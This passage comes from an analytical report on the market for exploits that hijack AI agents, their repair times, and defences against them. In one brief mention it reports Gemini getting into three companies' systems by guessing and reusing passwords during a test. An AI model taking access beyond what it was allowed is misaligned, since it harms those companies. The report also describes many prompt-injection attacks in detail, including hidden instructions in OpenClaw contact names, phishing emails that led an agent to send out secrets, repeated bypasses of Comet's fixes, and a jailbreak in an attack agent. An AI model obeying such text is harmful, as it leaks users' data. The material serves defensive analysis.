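The first used the name in a shared contact. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* explains that OpenClaw pasted the contact's name and number into the prompt between angle brackets. A name may also contain angle brackets, so the brackets did not reliably mark where the name ended. Imperva created a contact whose name field held a name, many spaces, and an instruction to download and run a program. WhatsApp shows only the start of a long name, so the victim did not see the instruction. When the victim passed the contact to the agent, for instance to look up the person's business,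 the agent ran the program.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix in version 2026.4.23, which moves contact names and the labels on shared locations into a separate part of the prompt marked as untrusted. Users have to install the new version themselves.

The second attack used emails with no hidden text. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that Varonis connected to a mailbox full of invented business data. An email from an outside address, signed as "Dan", the team lead, asked for access details during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back mock passwords and keys. A second email casually asked for the week's customer export, and the agent sent a list of 247 invented customers. Even in the stricter set-up, where Varonis had told the agent to verify senders first, it failed both tests.

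The agent did better against technical tricks. In the stricter set-up, it blocked a fake gift-card page at once. It also refused to connect to a malicious timesheet app after inspecting where the login request led.

Varonis recommends limits on what the agent can do. A person should approve the first message to any new address, and an agent that reads outside email should not have access to the whole customer database. No software update can set these limits for everyone, because each owner has to decide what the agent needs. The attack could therefore keep working for years against careless owners. It would still be a poor product for a broker, because anyone can write an email that claims to be from "Dan".

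### Repair times in eight cases

Three more attacks on hosted assistants have published dates. ShadowLeak used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out private data from OpenAI's own servers, so the theft left no visible sign on the victim's device or network. Radware (2025) found the attack and reported it on 18 June 2025. OpenAI silently fixed it in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. It confirmed the fix on 3 September, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*.

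The other two attacked Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, through a link. In *Reprompt*, Taler (2026) found that Copilot removed private data from the first web request but not from later ones, so he told it to do everything twice. In *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis researchers kept asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. One answer named an undocumented setting that had supposedly been disabled but still worked.

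| Attack and product | Kind of exploit | Reported | Fixed | Days between | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Chain, no click | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 | Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Prompt injection, no click | 18 June 2025 | August 2025 | 44–74 | OpenAI |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Chain, one click | August 2025 | January 2026 | 123–183 | Microsoft |
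| PleaseFix file theft, Comet | Prompt injection in an invitation | 22 October 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 112 | Perplexity |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Chain, one click | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 | Microsoft |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Chain, one click | Not stated | By 15 June 2026 | Unknown | Microsoft |
| Contact names, OpenClaw | Prompt injection through a harness flaw | Not stated | Version 2026.4.23 | Unknown | Developers, then every user |
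| Emails from "Dan", OpenClaw | Plausible request, no software flaw | Not stated | No patch | – | Every owner |

Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible repair times. The median of the five known times is between 112 and 150 days.

Somebody who kept one of these attacks secret could probably have used it for at least that long, because the attacks still worked even after the makers had the details. The main risks would have been that someone else found the attack, an unrelated update broke it or a victim noticed it. If an exploit worth $2 million a year to its owner lasted four months on average, rather than the six weeks in the earlier pricing example, its maximum price would be about $650,000. It would also still work after a broker's two weeks of validation, though perhaps not until the last instalment was due.

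Nearly half of the wait for Perplexity's first fix to Comet passed before the company contacted Zenity, which had reported the flaws, so the delays do not mean that the flaws were hard to repair. Bugcrowd, the company that handled the report, took 30 days to raise it to the highest priority. Perplexity first contacted Zenity 43 days after the report and sent a fix 50 days after that.

Five cases are a very small sample, and someone reported every one. When a government keeps an exploit secret, no finder is pressing for a fix. Zenity planned to publish after 90 days but extended the deadline to 120 when the first fix proved incomplete. Perplexity completed the fix on day 112. Without a deadline, the flaw might have lasted much longer.

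Finders also tend to publish only after the maker has fixed the flaw, so the slowest repairs are missing from any such list. CoSnitch, which took the longest to fix, became public on the day of its patch, and a table drawn up a month earlier would have left it out. Some quick repairs are probably missing too, because a flaw fixed in two days may not seem worth an article. The firms that write these accounts sell security products and gain from dramatic findings. This gives them a reason to choose striking cases, but not to invent dates that the makers could dispute.

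### Why a server-side fix reaches everyone at once

After somebody reports a flaw in a phone, the maker writes a patch and owners install it. The exploit still works on phones that never receive the update, often because they are too old.

The first stage can be slow when several companies share the code. The Dolby audio flaw, for example, took 139 days to fix on Samsung phones and 193 on Pixels. Google was much faster with two Chrome flaws from XBOW's project, fixing both within 27 days of the project's end. The makers of AI assistants took more than 27 days in every dated case in the table, so they have not been unusually quick at writing fixes.

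Their advantage comes in the second and third stages. If a tenth of phones never receive an update, and half of the remaining unpatched phones install it each month, about 21% of phones are still vulnerable after three months and about 10% after a year. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the share of customers who were vulnerable fell to zero without any action on their part. This was possible because every question to Copilot goes through Microsoft's computers, so an attacker cannot attack last month's version.

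This leaves no n-days to trade. A spyware vendor that sold a hijack of a hosted assistant to ten customers would lose it for all ten at the same time.

A fix may block new attacks without removing what an attacker has already planted. CoSnitch included a way to write instructions into Copilot's long-term memory through a web page that the victim asked Copilot to summarise. Those instructions stayed active in later conversations until somebody deleted them, even if the victim changed passwords. Zenity found a similar weakness in browsers whose agents trust the browsing history, where an attacker could plant false entries that remain until the user clears the history. A buyer who used such an attack before the fix might therefore keep some influence over the victim's agent afterwards.

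### Agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw has no central server from which its makers could fix every copy, so each owner has to hear of a new version and install it, as phone owners did before automatic updates became common. Security fixes also arrive close together. PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Flaws Let Prompt Injections Hijack Agent Configs (CVE-2026-35650)* describes flaws in all versions before 2026.4.20, including one that let injected text change the settings meant to restrain the agent. An owner who installed 2026.4.20 still needed 2026.4.23 to stop the attack through contact names.

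Published fixes also help people find new flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher turned OpenClaw's past security notices into rules for searching its code and found five more flaws. All were in the code that controls who may give the agent orders through services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. This code identified people by their display names, so an attacker could gain access by adopting an authorised user's name. OpenClaw's developers fixed these flaws too, but the fixes again reached only owners who updated.

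Self-hosted agents may also be better targets for someone who wants an attack to stay secret, because no single provider holds logs of everything the agents do. Each OpenClaw owner has only their own records, although the company that supplies the underlying model may see the prompts. The Dutch data protection authority has told people and organisations not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data. The more of them follow this advice, the less valuable OpenClaw's remaining users will be to spies.

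Coding agents fall between the two because the model runs on the provider's computers, while much of the harness runs on the programmer's own machine, where a flaw lasts until that machine gets the update. This delay may be why some flaws the makers already knew about still worked at the Berlin contest.

### Whether new attacks replace the old ones

The disclosed agent hijacks were stopped completely, but this took months, which only partly supports the common claim that individual hijacks stop working quickly. Repeated findings in the same product test the other part of that claim, that the general type of attack survives.

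Microsoft 365 Copilot has the longest record of disclosed hijacks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an exploit chain from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it that July. Six months later, Aim had a working exploit called EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed in May 2025. About a year after that fix, Varonis published SearchLeak, which got data out in almost the same way as EchoLeak but through a different Microsoft service on the approved list.

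Two attacks on Copilot Personal overlapped. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and CoSnitch in December, a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt. CoSnitch stayed open until August 2026. Going by these dates, Varonis had a working one-click attack on the product for about a year without a break, although neither attack alone lasted that long. A vendor with similar skills could have sold a year's access by subscription.

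*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that Radware revived ShadowLeak "with modest effort" as ZombieAgent after OpenAI fixed it. The new version also planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI patched it in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

Comet's repair was different because Perplexity changed ordinary code instead of relying on the model to resist. Such a harness fix can be permanent, but only if it covers every route to the same result, and Perplexity's first two fixes each left a route to the files open. Zenity got around the first within four days by putting a prefix in front of the file's address. Perplexity blocked the prefix 15 days later, and Zenity then got through by adding a harmless-looking ending such as ".pdf".

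These sequences are good evidence that a skilled team can replace a lost attack on the same product. They are weaker evidence of how easy this is, because the firms do not publish their failed searches and they return to products that have already yielded results. The replacements were also not always as good. EchoLeak needed no click, but all three later Copilot attacks did. A customer who required zero-click access to Copilot would have had nothing from this list after May 2025.

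Some techniques stop working as they become well known. Before Imperva tried contact names against OpenClaw, it hid the same instruction in an image, and the model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ignored it. Imperva thinks models have learned to resist hidden text in images because researchers have reported it so often. The contact name worked because it was unfamiliar. If Imperva is right, a seller's advantage lies in finding places to hide instructions that model makers have not yet trained against, and each publication leaves sellers with one fewer.

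### What makers must report under EU law

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected hardware and software to report actively exploited flaws in their products to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

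The duty to report begins only when the maker has reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, so a private report from a researcher is not enough. Even if the Act's duties had applied at the time, Microsoft would probably not have had to report EchoLeak, SearchLeak or CoSnitch, because nobody found evidence that attackers had used them. The duty also doesn't apply to brokers or governments that hold exploits. It could shorten the life of a hijack if the maker detects its use, but it doesn't affect hijacks that are kept unused.

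The Act covers hosted agents only in part. It applies to products and to any remote processing that the maker designed and that the product needs for one of its functions. Comet is a product because people install it. The servers behind an assistant's phone or desktop app probably count as part of that app. An agent that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act, though the EU's separate NIS2 rules may require its provider to report serious incidents. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, so volunteers who maintain a self-hosted agent may have no duty to report.

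## What has been bought, sold and used against agents so far

The firms that reported agent hijacks waited months for fixes, and a secret buyer could have used the attacks in the meantime. If such buyers exist, signs of them should appear in brokers' price lists, on criminal forums, in leaked hacking tools or in investigations of real attacks.

### Brokers' lists contain no agents

Trend Micro reproduced 28 priced entries from the list that the Emirati broker Crowdfense was showing on 4 April 2026. None is for an AI assistant, a coding agent or an agentic browser. Four are for phones, seven for desktop software, ten for routers and firewalls, and seven for business software such as mail servers. Six more products, all for running or protecting networks, are listed without a price.

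The list is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because it belongs to a buying programme that Crowdfense launched in 2024. ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, a 2026 article, still gives the same maximum prices for phone exploits. Crowdfense may not have revised the list since agents came into wide use.

Other brokers' offers add little. Paganini reports in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* that Operation Zero's September 2023 offers covered phones, two makes of firewall and Microsoft Word, but those offers are too old to show what it wants now. In the offer that Krebs on Security quotes, the Virginia company IRIS C2 asks for exploits "across all major platforms" but doesn't name an AI product.

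Brokers already pay for other routes to the data that office assistants can read. Crowdfense offers up to $250,000 for an exploit that runs an attacker's code on a Microsoft Exchange mail server, and the same for SharePoint, where many companies keep their documents. An attacker who hijacked Microsoft 365 Copilot could reach some of the same material, but usually only what one employee is allowed to see, whereas one who controlled the mail server might get everyone's mail.

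### One hacker's collection of tools

In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published an analysis of files taken from a spy's workstation. The analysis attributed them to Kimsuky, a North Korean group. Trend Micro thinks the owner was more likely aligned with China, partly because he used Chinese services and was inactive during Chinese holidays.

He had exploits for Ivanti devices, which companies use to let staff connect from outside, along with programs for hiding on a computer, controlling it remotely and evading security software. Trend Micro's inventory of his tools includes no attack on an AI agent, but his browsing history showed heavy use of AI services to translate code between programming languages, fix bugs and look up information.

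Leaked collections like this could reveal a stockpile of agent hijacks. But this one belonged to a single person who worked mainly on network equipment, and it dates from when far fewer offices had agents worth attacking.

### How a criminal exploit market works

The best baseline for criminal trade predates AI agents. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) studied a Russian forum he calls RuMarket, using its records from July 2010 to April 2017. He spent about six months building a believable identity before the administrators let him in. The forum punished cheats, and most sellers used its escrow service, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods.

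Prices ranged from $150 to $8,000, and most of the exploits targeted flaws that were already public. Sellers offered some exploits separately and built others into malware. They also rented out exploit kits for a week to a month. These kits are web servers that attack the browser of anyone sent to them.

To learn how sellers describe their goods, Allodi took 50 random posts that mentioned exploits and found 19 advertisements. Thirteen identified a known flaw, nine of them by its number in the public CVE catalogue. Of the other six, one offered a zero-day and five hardly described the goods. Seven of the 13 showed evidence of a sale, compared with one of the six. A difference that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the sample is too small to prove much. The pattern is plausible, though, because a buyer can look up a CVE number and check what the flaw allows before paying.

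Prompt injections fit badly into such a market. Few have a CVE number, and a seller can't describe one in detail without revealing it. RuMarket also banned the sale of material that was already public. When someone tried to sell a demonstration of a Windows flaw for $3,000, the administrators blocked him because the demonstration was public or soon would be. Many injection techniques would be barred for the same reason.

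Forums like RuMarket mainly sell exploits for known flaws, and hardly any of these exist for hosted assistants. But someone could sell an exploit for a numbered flaw in a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw under the forums' existing rules. If criminals begin to trade agent exploits as separate products, they may well start there.

### What criminals offer in 2026

Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (5 May 2026) describes ten advertisements from criminal sites, none of them for an attack on an AI agent. Nine give a price, from $75,000 to $200,000, with a median of $100,000. Five of those prices can be compared with Crowdfense's offers for exploits in the same products.

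| Product | Criminal seller's asking price, May 2026 | Crowdfense's top offer, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress | $105,000 | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Microsoft Outlook | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Microsoft Word | $180,000 | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Excel | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Someone with a working, exclusive WordPress exploit could apparently ask a broker for almost five times as much. The criminal sellers may be unable or unwilling to deal with a broker that works for governments. Their goods may also be worse than advertised. The Exchange seller, for instance, refers to flaws that Microsoft patched in 2021. Positive Technologies does not report any sales from the ten advertisements, which are selected examples rather than a survey of the trade.

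FoxxeLabs' *AI Agent Discovers First CVE-Attributed Windows Vulnerability* relays a report that criminals also sell stolen AI accounts, alongside email accounts and rented servers. A buyer might want such an account for free use of the model or for the private conversations in it, neither of which requires hijacking an agent.

The security firm Proofpoint found prompt injection tools advertised from about $150 a month, which is the closest thing to a separate trade in agent hijacks. The tools are rented out, much like the exploit kits on RuMarket, and renting suits attacks that need constant rewording. The low price also suggests that customers get little exclusivity. The cheapest zero-day in the May advertisements, an exploit for the website software Joomla, was priced at $80,000, more than 500 times the monthly fee.

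### Attacks carried out with AI

Most reports of AI in cyberattacks in 2026 describe attackers using their own agents. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen both state hackers and criminals adopt systems of several cooperating agents to speed up intrusions. According to FoxxeLabs, a state-sponsored group used a coding agent against about 30 targets in September 2025, and the AI handled 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The victims of such attacks don't need to be using AI, so the attacks aren't evidence of demand for agent hijacks.

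Some incidents have no outside attacker. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* includes Google's admission that Gemini, which nobody had hijacked, got into three real companies' systems during a security test in May 2026 by guessing passwords and reusing ones it found in public code.

### Attackers who use other people's models

A third kind of attack, LLMjacking, is easy to confuse with agent hijacking. In LLMjacking, attackers steal access to someone else's language model. The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the activity the decoy attracted.

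One group sent the decoy the complete working instructions for an attack agent, which was to scan the internet for targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The request included about 74 tool definitions and a jailbreak that presented reading secret files as ordinary development work. A day later, the decoy received another request, to decode a string containing a mining script apparently written for camera servers.

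The attackers supplied the instructions and tools but used the victim's model, and the victim paid for the computing. This also helped the attackers stay anonymous and avoid account bans. They did not need an exploit to reach the model because its owner had left it open to the internet.

The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans for models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed settings files, so the total counts probes rather than successful attacks. The honeypot did not run the mining script or carry out the agent's instructions, so neither did any harm. Such a decoy also cannot record prompt injections sent to people like Marta, because those arrive in their mailboxes.

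The attackers also looked for open Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect models to tools. These servers are more relevant to agent exploits because an attacker who finds one may be able to use the owner's tools and data. The security company Strobes describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a large campaign against exposed models and MCP servers that researchers uncovered between December 2025 and January 2026. Its page on the attackers attributes no exploited CVEs to them. Anyone planning such a campaign would have little reason to pay a broker for exploits while so many owners leave these systems exposed.

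### Supply-chain attacks that reached agents

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim already trusts. A group called TeamPCP did this to litellm, a Python package that programs use to communicate with many language models. FoxxeLabs reports that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained code for stealing passwords and keys and for spreading through a company's servers. The attack hit people who build AI products, but it did not require deceiving an agent.

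On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. Installing one ran a script that checked the computer for the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If the script found one, it used the victim's own agent in the attack, starting it with permission requests switched off and telling it to search for files likely to hold cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. The script then posted stolen data to a public page in the victim's GitHub account.

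The attackers had obtained the key for publishing Nx through a flaw in a publicly visible script that checked the titles of proposed changes. The agents' permission switches are documented features, so the attackers needed no secret flaw in the agents. Their code was already running on the victim's machine, so the agent saved them work but was not how they gained access.

An attack on the coding agent Cline in February 2026 was closer to the hijacks that researchers demonstrate. Cline's developers used an AI assistant to sort incoming bug reports. On 9 February, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a method that anyone could use to make the assistant run commands, by putting instructions in the title of a report, and then steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Cline switched the assistant off, but one publishing key still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to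 release an unauthorised version.

People downloaded that version roughly 4,000 times in eight hours, and it installed OpenClaw on their computers. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the direct harm was small, though the attacker could have installed something much worse. The attacker apparently got the key with Khan's technique, which cost nothing.

Secret exploits for coding agents could still be useful. PointGuard AI lists a flaw from September 2026 that let attackers replace trusted plugins with malicious code in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI without asking the user. A flaw like this would suit a broker far better than a prompt injection because it works on four products, gives access to programmers' computers and doesn't depend on manipulating a model.

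### Why no broker market is visible

The least convincing explanation is that buyers have no use for agent hijacks. Brokers already offer six-figure sums for ways into mail and document servers, and i-Soon's Chinese government customers paid for individual email accounts, so there is clearly demand for the data. Buyers may prefer older routes to it, which they understand and which give them more.

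Free methods may be good enough for attackers. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day in August 2025 on security flaws in AI tools, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. The Next Web cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. The Cline attacker only had to read a blog post, and LLMjacking doesn't require prompt injection.

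This explanation has the most support in the case of criminals, who can choose the easiest victims. It is less convincing for a government that wants one particular person's mail. As free methods stop working on the best-defended products, a secret method that works on them should become more valuable.

The market may be too young for brokers to list agent exploits. The phone market took eight years to reach million-dollar offers, and Crowdfense's list probably dates from before most companies had agents. But established brokers could quickly add agent exploits to their price lists, so this explanation gets weaker with each year that they don't.

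Finally, the trade may exist in private. According to Krebs on Security, none of the other US government contractors that buy exploits advertises as openly as IRIS C2. In China, buying programmes such as Nvwa once published their prices, but Trend Micro reports that regulatory changes have driven most of them out of public view. d'Antoine, who runs an offensive security company, writes that customers generally don't specify which exploits they want. A supplier might therefore offer a government an exploit that hijacks an AI office assistant, even though the government had never asked for one and it appeared on no price list.

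Private sales of phone exploits have taken years to come to light. The FBI confronted Peter Williams 40 months after he first approached Operation Zero. Google reported Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits, in March 2026, and researchers connect it to a spying campaign uncovered in 2023, according to ForkLog. A US defence contractor probably wrote it, and brokers probably resold it before criminals used it to rob cryptocurrency wallets. If a secret trade in agent hijacks began in early 2025 and took as long to surface as Williams's sales did, the public would learn of it in mid-2028.

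The public record therefore cannot yet separate a government market that is too young from one that is hidden. Better evidence could.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | Spyware vendors' offers from 2026 or later leak and include no way into AI assistants | A government contract pays for access to a target's assistant |
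| Free methods suffice | Investigators keep tracing real hijacks to published techniques | Attackers pay for hijacks of products on which published techniques fail |
| Too early | Public offers appear as agents spread and become harder to hijack | Brokers revise their lists several times and still leave agents out |
| Private trade | A leak, court case or provider's logs reveal an unpublished hijack shared by several customers | Several large leaks from brokers and spyware vendors contain no agent hijacks |

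Providers of AI assistants are best placed to find some of this evidence. Someone who searches the web for hidden instructions can count the pages that contain them, but can't tell how many agents followed them. A provider can search its logs for an attack's text, see which agents acted on it and check whether anyone had published the technique by then. If the same unpublished text turned up in the mailboxes of a journalist in one country and an opposition politician in another, a shared supplier would be a likely explanation.

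## What the evidence implies for agents with broad access

Nobody outside the trade can yet tell whether governments privately buy exploits that hijack agents. People who deploy agents still have to decide what each agent may access, and that decision largely determines what a hijack is worth. David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

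### One agent with three sets of permissions

Suppose three customers use the same agent and one prompt injection works on all of them. The first customer lets the agent read only public web pages. The second, Marta, lets it read her mail and send messages. The third, a software company, lets it run code with the company's credentials, the passwords and keys to its systems.

| | Public pages only | Reads mail and can send | Runs code with company credentials |
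|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | A false answer, such as a link to a fraudulent shop | Private letters, login codes and the ability to write as the victim | Source code, customer data and perhaps the means to publish software |
| Victims a year | 2,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Value of each victim | $5 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Average life of the attack | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Highest price worth paying | $3,200 | $65,000 | $480,000 |

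The prices come from the earlier formula, with a 10% discount rate and no maintenance. Most of the inputs are illustrative, but $10,000 is the lowest price the contractor i-Soon charged for a mailbox, and four months is about how long makers typically took to repair reported hijacks. The figure for the coding agent is six months because programmers have to install some of its fixes themselves.

The attack is worth about 150 times as much against the company as against the reader of public pages, although it reaches far fewer victims. The count of five companies may also understate its reach, because an attacker who can publish a company's software can reach its customers, as happened when about 4,000 people downloaded the unauthorised version of Cline.

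Broad permissions can also make a hijack harder to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

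### Keeping private data, untrusted text and a way out apart

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. Marta's assistant has all three. To steal the bank's letter, a thief needs the assistant to read a stranger's message containing the instructions, have access to the letter and be able to send it out, so removing any one of these abilities stops the theft.

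Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as making a payment, which can do harm without leaking data.

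Marta could follow the rule by letting the assistant read mail only from people she trusts, but it would then miss mail from new clients, and a thief who had broken into a trusted person's account could still reach it. A mail assistant with no access to private data would be pointless. The least restrictive option is probably to let it read and draft freely but send only to approved addresses or after she has checked the message.

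An agent's properties can also change partway through a job. In Meta's example, the agent first researches on the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Neither Willison nor Meta measured how many attacks this approach stops or how many legitimate tasks it prevents. Removing an assistant's send button also leaves other ways for data to get out. EchoLeak got data out of Copilot through an image address, and Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless". A hijacked assistant that cannot send anything can still mislead its user. It might tell Marta that a client's bank details have changed, and she would make the payment herself. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

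### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates the agent's plan from text written by strangers. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before each use of a tool.

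If Marta asks for a summary of her unread mail, the program fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows her the result. This program has no step for sending mail, and no wording in the stranger's message can add one. If she asks for a reply to a client, the program does have a sending step, and hostile text might change what goes into the reply. A security rule can limit the damage, for instance by blocking any message that contains data from her bank letters unless the recipient is allowed to see it.

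Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents built on five models, without any such rules. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test was too easy to show how much CaMeL helps the strongest models.

CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed in a separate test of 112 professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports comparable performance with and without CaMeL on AgentDojo, an earlier test for single agents, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on how the agents are arranged.

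All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinator pasted the summary into its order, and the messaging agent treated the whole order as a trusted request, so it also emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. No attack succeeded after that, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points.

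The design works less well for agents that operate a screen, because the planner cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan in advance for everything that might appear. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also steer the agent down a branch that was already in the plan. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead the agent to click through to a malicious site.

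The design cannot support some useful requests. For example, Marta could not tell the assistant to do whatever a client asks in an email, because the assistant would then have to take its plan from the untrusted message.

### Credentials that expire with the job

An agent often holds a key that works for months and grants more access than the current task requires. An attacker who hijacks the agent and copies the key can keep using it without controlling the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting each key to the exact resources, operations and time needed, and replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the task is complete.

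In the software company's case, suppose three quarters of the $200,000 comes from using stolen keys after the agent has finished its work. Keys that expire when the job ends would cut the highest price worth paying from $480,000 to about $120,000. Such keys would also have blocked the attack on Cline if the thief had copied the publishing key before using it, since that key still worked eight days after the method became public.

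Expiring keys do not stop an attacker who acts during the job, or who hijacks the agent again the next morning and gets a fresh key. The main drawback is the engineering work of issuing keys for each task, and jobs also fail when they need something nobody anticipated. The guidance includes no measurements of the benefit or the drawbacks.

### What people approve without reading

Many agents ask for the user's approval before taking a risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

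An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would.

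People judge an agent's requests better when they see the consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 volunteers on requests from an agent. Two thirds of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In the paper's main example, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction made the agent fill a file with raw invoice data, and the agent later asked to send that file to the auditor.

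Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2% with a screen that repeated the user's original restriction and explained what the file contained. With that screen, they also took twice as long, about 33 seconds, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%). With a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, but the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

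These volunteers refused unsafe requests more often than Anthropic's testers did, probably because judging requests was their whole task and half the requests were unsafe. Marta's situation is closer to the testers'. If she had to approve every outgoing message but caught only 13.6% of the thefts, the most a buyer should pay to hijack assistants like hers would fall from $65,000 to about $56,000. If she caught them at the rate for the best screen, it would fall to about $16,000. It could fall further if a refusal led someone to investigate.

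In practice, most prompts are much less informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that they usually show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear.

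Anthropic now uses an automated check to review each action instead. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so that test reveals little about how well the check works. Trajectory Labs also used attacks tuned to an older model, whereas a buyer could take out a subscription and practise against the current model and check.

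Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual requests. Some rejections are surely matters of taste, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

### What government agencies advise

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, co-wrote the Australian guidance with agencies from Canada and New Zealand. Under the guidance, organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A person should approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Read literally, the guidance rules out Marta's assistant, because a lawyer's mail is sensitive.

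The guidance refers readers to *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards agency, NIST, which did not co-write the guidance. Under zero trust, a system checks each request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

In August 2026 the NCSC published further advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. According to DIGIT, it says organisations should first work out how much autonomy an agent needs, because the possible damage grows with that autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or agent framework.

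### Withholding access or managing the risk

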